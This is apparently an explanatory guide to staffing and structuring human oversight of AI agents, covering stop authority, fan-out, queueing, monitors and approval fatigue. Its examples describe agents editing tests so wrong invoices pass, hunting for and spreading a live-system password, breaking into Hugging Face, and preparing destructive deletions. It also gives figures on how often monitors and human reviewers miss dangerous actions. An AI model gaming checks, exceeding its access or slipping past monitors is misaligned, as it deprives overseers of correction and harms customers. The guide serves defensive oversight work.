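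Stop authority is the recognized right to pause or shut down an agent without asking further permission. The decision-maker has it for every agent at all times, and the person on watch can pause any agent. If only the decision-maker could pause agents, one missed phone call could leave them running for hours. Only the decision-maker can restart an agent that someone else on the team has paused, because an unnecessary pause usually just wastes some time, while an unwise restart can do much more harm. OpenAI restarted ExploitGym on July 7, and its agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

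Pausing an agent can also be dangerous. Mission control had the coolant loops on Atlantis shut off, which saved the heat exchanger but left the shuttle without cooling. The controllers had about ten minutes before the fuel cells would start to reach critical temperatures, and they had to restart the loops one at a time. Stopping some agents takes similar care, so before each agent starts, the task owner should write down how to stop it safely and tell the person on watch if it can't simply be switched off.

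The team should put all this authority in writing, so that a junior engineer who pauses a director's project overnight can show that they were allowed to. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a nonprofit that does research for the US government, recommends that a security operations center have a charter, signed by executives, that sets out what it can do.

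The keeper of permissions has no exact counterpart in the older control rooms, because aircraft and spacecraft can't copy themselves or collect passwords. The keeper's list should include every saved copy of a model, such as the one OpenAI overlooked until July 29. The keeper can remove access immediately, but can add it only if the task owner requests it and the decision-maker approves.

In a course on working with agents, Anthropic recommends giving every person and agent a defined role and leaving the most important decisions to people. The course's team-planning exercise covers who leads each job, who prepares the work and how someone will check it, but not who will do the checking, so a team could complete it with the task owner in charge of everything.

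### A team of three

Suppose Ines has two colleagues, Marek and Leila, to help with the billing migration. Ines is the task owner. Marek watches the agents and investigates problems. Leila is the decision-maker and manages the agents' permissions. Three people can't watch around the clock for four days, so they pause the agents whenever none of them is available.

On Wednesday morning, the record of changed files shows that the invoice agent has edited a test. Marek pauses the agent and checks that it has stopped. He compares the two versions of the test and finds that the new one ignores one-cent differences. He asks Ines whether this matters. She says the invoices must match to the cent, so the agent has broken the main requirement. But she thinks the fault in the code is small, and she'd like to restart the agent before lunch because Friday is close.

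Leila says no for now. The other eleven agents may have done the same thing, so she asks Marek to check their tests first. He finds another edited test, in the refunds code. Leila makes all the test files read-only, Ines restores the originals, and the agents are running again by mid-afternoon. Ines has lost a few hours of work, but on her own she might have fixed the invoice test and never looked at the refunds code.

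Marek's two jobs sometimes conflict. While he reads the invoice code, he isn't watching the other agents, much as the assistant in the Washington tower was taking notes when she should have been watching the aircraft. Unlike her, he can pause the other eleven. He could also have Leila watch them, as long as he tells her and she agrees.

Leila can combine her roles because she can add access only when Ines asks for it, so two people see every increase. If an agent misuses access that Leila approved, Marek should report his findings to someone else as well as to Leila. Ines shouldn't take on either of Leila's roles, even for an afternoon. If she had both, she could give her own agents access to the live billing system and restart them after Marek had paused them.

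With only two people, Marek would have to take on Leila's roles and rule on his own investigations. That is a weakness, but a smaller one than having Ines do it, because Marek doesn't have to deliver the migration. If Marek normally works for Ines, Ines's manager should find someone else for the watch or take over Marek's performance review while it lasts.

### A team of twelve

Twelve people would be far too many for one migration, so suppose the company has four projects of this size. Ines and three others are task owners. Six people take turns keeping watch and investigating. One person is the decision-maker, and another manages the permissions. The rota also lists a deputy for the decision-maker, chosen from those of the six who are neither on watch nor investigating that day.

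The six rotate through the watch so that it doesn't become a first tier. Having the same junior people watch dashboards every week and pass anything interesting to their seniors would recreate the worst job in cybersecurity. Investigators should specialize by subject, as flight controllers do in mission control's front room. One might know databases and another the payment software, but each would take both easy and difficult cases.

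On a quiet day one person can watch all four projects. The tower in Washington worked in much the same way. The controller could have asked to split the work and the supervisor could have ordered it, but each relied on his own sense of how busy it was. The team therefore needs a rule for when to add a second person, with a threshold set in advance and based on something software can count, such as the number of running agents or unanswered alerts. The team should also record why it is leaving the work to one person. The decision-maker needs breaks as much as anyone else does.

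Suppose the invoice agent edits its test again. The person on watch pauses the agent, tells an investigator what they saw, and goes back to watching the other projects. The investigator talks to Ines and handles the case until it is closed, including checking that the repair worked, so context can be lost at only one handover. The investigator also checks the other three projects, because their agents run on the same model. The keeper protects the tests in all four.

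The larger team will probably be slower at first. Marek needed one conversation with Ines to understand the test, but an investigator who has spent the week on another project may need an hour of background reading. In return, someone keeps watching throughout the investigation, and three other task owners learn about a problem their own agents may have.

### Do separate overseers know enough?

The main objection to these roles is that the task owner knows the work best. Ines knows why the test exists, what she told the tax agent on Monday, and which features the company plans to drop. Marek could easily mistake a sensible change for a serious fault, or the reverse.

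Responders may need help from the people who built or run the system. In one case that Sundaramurthy and colleagues followed, internal testers found a weakness in one of the company's web servers. The first-tier analysts discovered that an outsider was already trying to exploit it, but the company still asked the programmer who had written the code to help explain it. At OpenAI, the responders on June 27 may not have known that each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, which the people running the test could have told them.

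Training can close some of the gap. According to Mattes and colleagues, a back-room thermal officer needed over a year of training, and becoming the front-room controller who handled cooling during launch and landing took an average of about six years after being hired. But the shuttle changed slowly, while agents' models and tools can change within months and a migration may be over in a week. An oversight team will therefore never know Ines's project as well as a flight controller knew the shuttle.

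The usual reply is that task owners want their agents to continue. Ines promised the migration for Friday, so she has a reason to accept an innocent explanation for the edited test. This can affect her judgment even if she is honest. OpenAI's executives reportedly also cited release dates when two employees warned them about monitoring.

Pressure to continue can also come from people well above the task owner. In May 2023, the facility that directs aircraft toward Reagan National asked to cut the airport's maximum arrivals from 36 to 32 an hour in the conditions that applied on the night of the collision. The tower's operations manager told the NTSB that district management called the request "too political". The FAA cut the rate to 30 after the accident, and the NTSB lists the old rate as a contributing factor. On an oversight team, a decision-maker who isn't the task owner would still not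 be independent if they reported to the director who promised the Friday deadline.

Separate overseers have interests of their own. If Leila's manager blames her for every accident but never for a delay, she'll stop agents too readily, and Ines will start looking for ways around her. Judging her by how few agents she stops would be worse. The company should review some of her decisions, including both restarts that went badly and pauses that turned out to be unnecessary.

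So Ines should explain what the agent was supposed to do, and Leila should decide whether it restarts. Leila has to hear from Ines first, and if nobody can reach Ines, the agent stays paused unless the pause is causing harm. This lets Leila use most of what Ines knows without basing the decision on Ines's deadline. It also takes time and at least one other person, so Ines can supervise an agent by herself if it is only drafting a report that she will read before anyone else does. The migration justifies the extra time and person because it will change what customers pay, and they can't check the code first.

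## How many agents can a team supervise?

The rule for adding a second person to the watch needs a number. That number depends on the span of supervision, which is how many agents one person or team can supervise adequately. No figure has been settled for AI agents. The best starting point is robotics, where researchers have studied for more than twenty years how many robots one person can run.

### The fan-out estimate

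Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a very simple robot. It drives in whatever compass direction a person gives it, and when it reaches an obstacle it stops and waits. Neglect time is how long the robot keeps working acceptably well without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term interaction effort, because much of the work is thinking, which a stopwatch can miss. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep going:

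fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. While the person deals with it, nine others can be running, so the fan-out is ten.

A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Halving a robot's speed roughly doubles its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it gets no more work done. A robot can also look effective while it is heading into a dead end. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed this and stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong.

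A team can easily make the same mistake with AI agents by measuring neglect time as the time until an agent asks a question. The invoice agent that edited its test never asked one. For an oversight team, neglect time should end when an unnoticed mistake could start to do real damage, which may be long before the agent stops.

Interaction time is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood count how many robots a person keeps active, then use the equation to calculate the effort each one takes. An oversight team could do the same. Suppose agents run for 114 minutes at a time, and a person keeps only 12 running despite having more agents available. Each agent must then be taking about ten minutes of that person's time, even if the logs show six-minute conversations.

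### Waiting and catching up

The original formula assumes that someone attends to a robot the moment it needs help. Mary Cummings, Jacob Crandall and their colleagues later added the time it spends waiting. A robot may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person has turned to it but is still working out what it was doing. It may also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help, which is a loss of situational awareness. The corrected formula is:

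fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The original formula gives 20 agents per person when each agent runs for 114 minutes and then needs six minutes of attention. If each agent also waits an average of six minutes for that attention, the corrected formula gives ten or eleven.

Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested the correction in 2008 in a simulation where each person supervised four drones with varying amounts of automation. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, and lost situational awareness caused more of the waiting than queues did. When the software acted by itself unless the person objected, the predicted number still fell by 36%.

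In an experiment by Crandall and Cummings (2007), an operator directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze and get out. Scores stopped improving before the number of robots reached eight, and the extra robots mostly gave the operator more to keep track of.

These numbers don't transfer directly to AI agents. The simulated robots needed attention every minute or so, while a coding agent may run for hours. Crandall and Cummings also assumed that the robots' tasks were independent, whereas Ines's twelve agents edit the same copy of a program. But the correction for catching up probably matters more for agents, because a supervisor has far more to catch up on after an agent has programmed for two hours than after a robot has driven for a minute. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard,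 Frase and colleagues (2026) expect agents to add to their supervisors' load because they are opaque, adapt as they go and delegate work to other agents. The paper reviews 240 testing practices but leaves the question of how well people can supervise agents to later research.

### Forty agents in a queue

Suppose a company runs forty of these agents, each working for 114 minutes and then needing six minutes of someone's time. With a fan-out of 20, two people would be enough if the requests came exactly three minutes apart, because each person would finish with one agent just as the next one needed help.

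Forty agents make 20 requests an hour and one person can handle ten, so two people would be fully occupied. But real requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and independently, some will come in bunches, and two people will have no spare time to clear them, so the wait will grow without limit. The table shows what happens with more people, assuming that the time each request takes also varies at random around six minutes.

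| People on watch | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Growth in backlog if requests triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All, eventually | No limit | 40 an hour |
| 3 | 44% | 2.7 minutes | 30 an hour |
| 4 | 17% | Half a minute | 20 an hour |
| 5 | 6% | 7 seconds | 10 an hour |

The average includes requests that someone answers immediately. With three people, the unlucky 44% wait about six minutes each.

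Four people are busy with requests only half the time. Their spare time keeps the wait for a response short, and it is the only time they have to look at agents that haven't asked for anything. A manager might see it as waste and give them other work.

The last column is the most worrying because a single fault, such as a broken test server or an unfamiliar date format, can affect all forty agents at once. If requests triple to 60 an hour, four people can answer only 40, so the backlog grows by 20 every hour. Keeping up would take seven people.

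Even without a fault, requests can bunch up if the agents start together. If someone launches all forty at nine o'clock, they will all need help at around 10:54, and with four people on watch the last agent will wait 54 minutes. Starting them three minutes apart avoids this, and the only drawback is a slower start.

How a backlog grows depends on whether the agents stop while they wait. If they stop, the backlog limits itself, because a stopped agent makes no new requests. Under the same assumptions, two people would leave about four of the forty agents idle, and the average wait would settle at around 13 minutes. If requests tripled with four people on watch, about 13 agents would be idle, waiting 20 minutes each. This wastes computing time, but the interactive agents at Anthropic already spend about 80% of their elapsed time waiting for people.

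If the agents keep working while they wait, the progress page looks much better because all forty are running. But after three hours of the same fault, 60 requests are unanswered, and the agents have done unsupervised work based on their own guesses about each one. Agents should therefore stop by default when they ask about something that matters, unless stopping would do damage.

### Waymo's remote assistants

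Waymo uses a small staff to support a large fleet of driverless taxis. When a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistants. One of them answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Assistants can suggest a path around an obstacle, but they don't drive the car, and its software can reject their suggestions.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. This is the latest public staffing count. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). With the same staff, that would be 64 vehicles per person, but Waymo has probably hired more people.

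*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported in October that the company wanted 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty at once. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars' requests for help per mile have been falling.

The ratio doesn't measure how busy the assistants are. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo refused to disclose how often its cars ask for help. The other six companies the senator's office questioned also refused, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Outsiders can calculate only an upper limit. One person has 3,600 seconds an hour to divide among 43 vehicles, so the average vehicle can take at most about 84 seconds of attention an hour. Vehicles on the road may take more, because some of the 43 are parked or charging at any given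 moment.

An oversight team would be wrong to adopt 43 as a target. Waymo's assistants answer questions and don't monitor the cars, so they won't help a car that doesn't recognize a problem. An oversight team also has to find the agents that go wrong without asking for help. Telling a car whether a road is clear takes seconds, whereas Marek had to compare two versions of a test and talk to Ines before he understood what the invoice agent had done.

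Quick answers can also be wrong. The senator's report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

### When the requests surged

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told its California regulator that the cars operated well for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

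Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but The Voice of San Francisco explains that some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

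The surge also held up the city's emergency dispatchers when they tried to report it. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's transportation agency, SFCTA, says Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

This looks much like the tripled requests in the forty-agent example. Waymo plans its staffing from records of demand by city and time of day, which is sensible when cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, but on December 20 hundreds got stuck for the same reason. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and said it didn't appear to be a fault in the cars' software. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Cummings, whose research on drones showed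 how much waiting reduces capacity, thought the trouble was foreseeable.

Part of the problem was an old rule requiring confirmation checks. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet then became too large for them. An oversight team could make the same mistake by writing an approval rule for five agents and leaving it in place for forty.

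Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. This is easy to copy, and it would have been useful in December, when nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo told the city that it hadn't suspended service immediately because it wanted passengers to finish their trips. It says it can now increase staffing during major incidents, but at a city hearing in March it couldn't say by how many people.

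The other main fix lets Waymo tell all its cars that an area has lost power, so they don't need to ask about each dark traffic light, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports. This shortens the queue but removes a human check. Waymo had fairly good grounds for doing so, since its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the outage. Similarly, once two agents had asked how to read the old date format, Ines could tell all twelve. But she should first check that they have the same problem, because a wrong answer does more damage when it goes to twelve agents instead of one.

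Adding staff and reducing questions doesn't settle what a car should do while it waits for an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe condition from one that pauses where it is. An AI agent that pauses while it has a database locked can block other work, much as a taxi stopped in an intersection blocks traffic.

### Splitting the work

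Splitting a busy sector gives each air traffic controller fewer aircraft to follow. But every aircraft that crosses the new boundary needs a handoff, and its pilots have to change radio frequency. If supervisors keep splitting sectors, controllers eventually spend so much time coordinating that further splits don't help. A split also takes a few minutes of the first controller's attention, so the best time for it is before traffic builds.

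Waymo pools its requests, so any qualified assistant can answer any car. Pooling makes waits much shorter because, without it, one person is often swamped while another has nothing to do. Four people sharing forty agents answer after half a minute on average. If each handled ten agents alone, the average wait would be six minutes, or about four if the agents stopped while waiting.

People work faster on agents they know, a benefit of splitting that the queue calculation leaves out. If each request still takes six minutes, pooling gets agents back to work much sooner. If familiarity cuts that to three minutes, an agent that shares a supervisor with nine others waits only about a minute and is working again after four minutes, compared with six and a half under pooling. The two arrangements break even when familiarity cuts the handling time to a little over four minutes. Familiarity could plausibly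 save that much on a billing migration, where understanding the question can take longer than answering it, but it won't on simple permission requests.

A team can also mix the two. Each person follows the agents on one or two projects, and anyone who is free takes a request that has waited longer than a set time.

### Capping the number of running agents

Splitting only works while there are spare people, so air traffic control also limits the traffic. In the United States, FAA software predicts how many aircraft will be in each sector and warns traffic managers when the forecast exceeds a number set for that sector, typically no more than about 18. The managers then decide whether to limit traffic. They can space the aircraft farther apart, send some around the sector, or hold departures on the ground, where a delay uses little fuel and needs much less of a controller's attention.

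An oversight team can cap the number of running agents according to how many people are on watch. To set the cap, the team needs to know how often its agents ask for help and how long each request takes to handle, including the time the person needs to catch up. It also has to choose the longest wait it will accept, based on what could go wrong in the meantime. For example, KQED reports that a California law with a July 2026 deadline requires that first responders be able to reach a person at a driverless-car company within 30 seconds.

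In the forty-agent example, four people can keep the average wait to half a minute. If one of them leaves, capping the number of agents at thirty preserves the ratio of ten per person, but the wait roughly doubles to a minute. With two people and twenty agents, the wait is two minutes. Smaller teams are worse at handling requests that arrive close together, so the cap has to fall faster than the number of people to keep the wait from growing. These figures count only people on duty, and staffing one position day and night takes several employees.

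When the forecast goes over the cap, the team should delay new agents first, because an agent that hasn't started has no half-finished work and nobody waiting for an answer. If that isn't enough, the team can call in another person or pause the least urgent work. Whoever manages permissions can enforce the cap by refusing passwords and keys to any agent over the cap. Subagents should count toward the cap too, or one agent could start ten more without breaking the rule.

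The cap should also fall when agents start sending requests more often. If a shared fault triples the requests, four people who were supervising 40 agents can give the same service to only about 13, so the person on watch should pause the other 27 until someone finds the fault. Task owners will object to such a drastic step, so the team should agree on it in advance and have software send an alert when requests rise.

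Limiting the kind of work agents do can also help. In November 2026, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide after its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, but it kept them running on city streets. An oversight team could similarly stop its agents from changing databases during a busy night but let them keep writing documentation.

All of this assumes that a person supervises each agent individually. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when it restarted ExploitGym in July, and at ten agents per person it would have needed thousands of people to supervise them. People can supervise runs of that size only as a whole, so the agents' isolation has to be much stronger and software has to choose which agents a person looks at.

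## Which alerts and requests should reach a person?

An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that reviews agents' activity and alerts a person when something may need attention. Agents also send requests, either to ask a question or to get permission that the team's rules require. People can miss problems because too few of these messages reach them, or because so many do that they stop reading carefully.

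### One alert from start to finish

On Tuesday afternoon, the tax agent in Ines's migration can't log in to the test database because its password has expired. Instead of asking for a new one, it searches the old billing code and finds a password for the live billing system, left in the code by a programmer years ago. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent that couldn't log in began searching settings files for other credentials.

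The monitor has a rule about password searches, so it alerts Marek, who is on watch. Marek first sorts the alert, taking a minute or two to decide whether it could be serious and how soon someone has to act. A password for the live system could be very serious, so he pauses the agent and checks that it has stopped.

He then checks records that the agent can't edit, because the agent's own summary mentions only a login problem. The live system's login record shows that nobody has tried the password. But the record of changed files shows that the agent put the password in the shared copy of the program, where the other eleven agents could read it.

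Marek can't fix that himself, so he escalates to Leila, who manages permissions. She changes the live system's password and, at Ines's request, gives the tax agent a new one for the test database. Leila had approved the agents' access to the old code, so Marek also sends his findings to her manager. Before he closes the alert, he confirms that the old password no longer works and that no other agent tried it. He also records the cause and marks the alert as real, because the team will need to know how many of its alerts are real. Leila then restarts the agent.

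### Why most alerts are false

Dangerous actions have a low base rate, meaning they are rare to begin with, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts.

Suppose the twelve agents take 100,000 actions over the four days, and ten of those actions are dangerous. When Anthropic tested its monitor on its employees' sessions, the monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, Ines's monitor would catch about eight of the ten dangerous actions and raise about 400 false alerts.

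share of alerts that are real = 8.3 ÷ (8.3 + 400) = 2%

So 98% of the alerts are false, although the monitor judged 99.6% of ordinary actions correctly. At six minutes each, Marek would need about 41 hours to investigate them all, which is more than he works in four days. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
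|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.2% |

Catching all ten dangerous actions would barely raise the share of the monitor's alerts that are real, to 2.4%. Cutting false alerts by 90% instead would raise it to 17%.

Anthropic reduces false alerts by checking actions in two stages. A fast check flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower one reconsiders only what the first has flagged. In Ines's migration, the second stage would cut false alerts from about 8,500 to 400. But it also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions to test on, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 30%.

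Marek's 400 false alerts probably have far fewer than 400 causes. If all twelve agents run the same cleanup script and the monitor wrongly flags it as sabotage, he can read the script once and close every alert about it.

### False alarms in security operations centers

Security analysts have dealt with this problem for years. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers (SOCs). Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one SOC, and estimates varied. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts, while another judged 50 in every 200 to be legitimate.

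Some interviewees distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. In a false alarm, the tool is wrong. One company sold a product, apparently a folding table, whose name matched the database command "drop table", so every sale set off an alarm for a hacking technique. A benign trigger is a correct alarm about something the organization allows, such as an outdated version of Java it has decided to keep. The researchers concluded that most alarms people call false are benign triggers.

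Mistaken alerts and accurate alerts about permitted actions need different fixes. If Ines's monitor wrongly flags a harmless script as sabotage, someone should improve the monitor. If it correctly flags an agent for deleting fake customer records from the test database, which Ines allows, someone should add her permission to the monitor's instructions.

People need this information too. One security operations center investigated a flood of strange network traffic, which turned out to come from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned. The networking team sat next to the analysts and didn't know about it either. Ines should warn Marek before she has the agents do anything unusual.

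*Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, based on interviews with eight analysts and ten managers, found much less concern. Fifteen of the 18 said false positives weren't a major issue. They may have been using the term more narrowly, and they all adjusted their alarms by hand to remove false ones. One manager explained that he could eliminate every false positive, but he would then miss some real attacks.

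In the same interviews, managers and analysts disagreed about automation and performance measures. Among those who answered each question, 78% of managers but only 33% of analysts thought their SOC had too little automation. Half of the analysts thought its performance measures were ineffective, compared with 10% of managers. That 10% is a single manager, so the exact gaps mean little. But the analysts reasonably complained that managers count things like incidents and closed tickets without learning whether the SOC is doing its job. If Marek's manager counted closed alerts, Marek would have a good reason to close the password alert as soon as he saw that nobody had logged in, before he found the copy in the shared program.

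Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on too many alarms because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines.

Too many alerts can lead to alert fatigue, in which people respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all. *REFINE* (2026), which proposes an AI system for sorting alerts, claims that mental overload directly makes analysts worse at sorting, citing a 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues.

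### AI help with sorting

AI can take over some of the work behind each alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations center. For a typical alert, an analyst checked whether an outside address was known to be malicious, found which machine had contacted it, identified that machine and looked up its owner. Each step used a different system. Analysts spent most of their time copying details between browser tabs and very little deciding whether the attack was real.

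The researchers built an AI agent that did these lookups and drafted a report, leaving the decision to the analyst. The agent could read records but not change them, so a mistake could only waste an investigation. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused its output in the closing report, and its heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. The researchers credit the high reuse mainly to making the evidence easy to check, for example by adding screenshots of the lookups.

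These results are promising, but the time savings are based on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Use was also voluntary and limited to experienced analysts. The 90% reuse rate doesn't show that the reports were correct, because analysts may have stopped checking them.

Practitioners share this worry. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 of them at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for routine work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. As they handed more work to the models, their main concern shifted from false alarms to attacks missed because people relied too much on AI. Banstola and colleagues also cite a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong.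 An AI model could reasonably collect the records on the tax agent for Marek, but he should open the record of changed files himself.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. An OpenAI model reviews everything an agent saw and did in a session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It refers the more serious cases to people.

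IT Brief UK reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation teams. Many came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

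OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly, and to fewer than one for every 10,000 sessions. These figures don't include how many of the alerts were real problems, or how many serious cases the monitor missed. The monitor did flag every session that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out problems that both the monitor and employees missed.

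The 30-minute delay is less reassuring for long-running agents because it starts when the session ends. If an agent does something dangerous in the first minute of a six-hour session, the alert could arrive six and a half hours later. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that shorter delays could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

### When people approve almost everything

Anthropic's coding agent used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to pay more attention when a request is about the direction of the work.

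To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue.

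Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised its catch rate by less than one percentage point.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than Ines would be with her billing software. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its product. Still, the stakes stayed the same throughout each session, so low stakes alone can't explain why people got worse. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

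People change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

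Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, while The Decoder says they don't intervene much more often than less experienced users. Both readings fit the numbers. The interruption rate nearly doubles, but nobody knows whether users were watching during the other 91% of turns. Users with 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, because people who disliked working this way could have quit long before.

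### Ask first, keep watch or stop automatically?

The strictest common rule requires a person to approve every consequential action. Its great advantage is that it can prevent harm, whereas monitoring cannot recall an email an agent has already sent. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), cited in Anthropic's February study, go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk grows with their autonomy.

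Whether a team can follow the rule depends on which actions count as consequential. If all 100,000 actions in Ines's migration did, approving them at ten seconds each would take 278 hours, and ten seconds is hardly enough time for a review. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. If only irreversible actions needed approval, Ines's team would have 800 requests to review at that rate. Spending two minutes on each would take 27 hours, which three people could manage over four days. Having far fewer requests should also help them stay alert.

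Anthropic opposes requiring approval for every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can step in when needed. The later experiment with 1,053 testers strongly supports the claim about friction and safety. But people can step in only if they notice a problem, and Ines noticed the edited test on Wednesday only because she happened to look. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from software, which people can test before release, and that monitoring may work less well where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so it disagrees with the stricter rule less than it might seem.

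A third option is to let software stop the action first and have a person review it afterward. Anthropic's auto mode works roughly this way. When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts a person, or shuts the agent down if it is running where nobody can answer. Most false alerts therefore lead the agent to try again and never reach a person. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its version blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

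The best argument for stopping agents automatically is that a person may respond too slowly. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down about two thousand groups of running programs and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If it had only alerted someone, that person would probably have responded too late.

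The breach at Target shows what can happen without an automatic response. The tool that detected the malware could have deleted it automatically, but the retailer's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because false alarms make SOCs reluctant to let software do anything that could disrupt the business. That reluctance is understandable. With the error rates from Anthropic's test, an automatic check would wrongly block about 100 of Ines's agents' actions every day and still miss one or two of the ten dangerous ones. Someone should review the blocked actions later, since an agent that is blocked repeatedly may be working toward something it shouldn't.

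A team can use all three methods and choose between them based on how bad the harm could be, how quickly it could happen and whether anyone could undo it. An agent should go ahead with rewriting a file if the old version is easy to restore, and someone can check a sample of its changes later. It should ask before doing anything serious and permanent. If an action could do serious damage within seconds, software has to block it, because no person will be quick enough. Slower problems, such as a gradual decline in the quality of the translated code, leave time for a person to look before deciding.

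How easily a team can undo an action also changes over time. A wrong invoice is easy to correct while it is in the test database but much harder once a customer has paid it. An action that needed no approval on Tuesday may therefore need it on Friday, when the company is about to switch to the live database.

### Time limits and default actions

One SOC manager interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* gave staff 30 minutes to contain the most serious attacks, one or two hours for the next two levels, and 24 or 48 hours for the least serious. Staff met these limits 87% of the time. A team needs to decide in advance what happens when a limit is missed, as it was the other 13% of the time.

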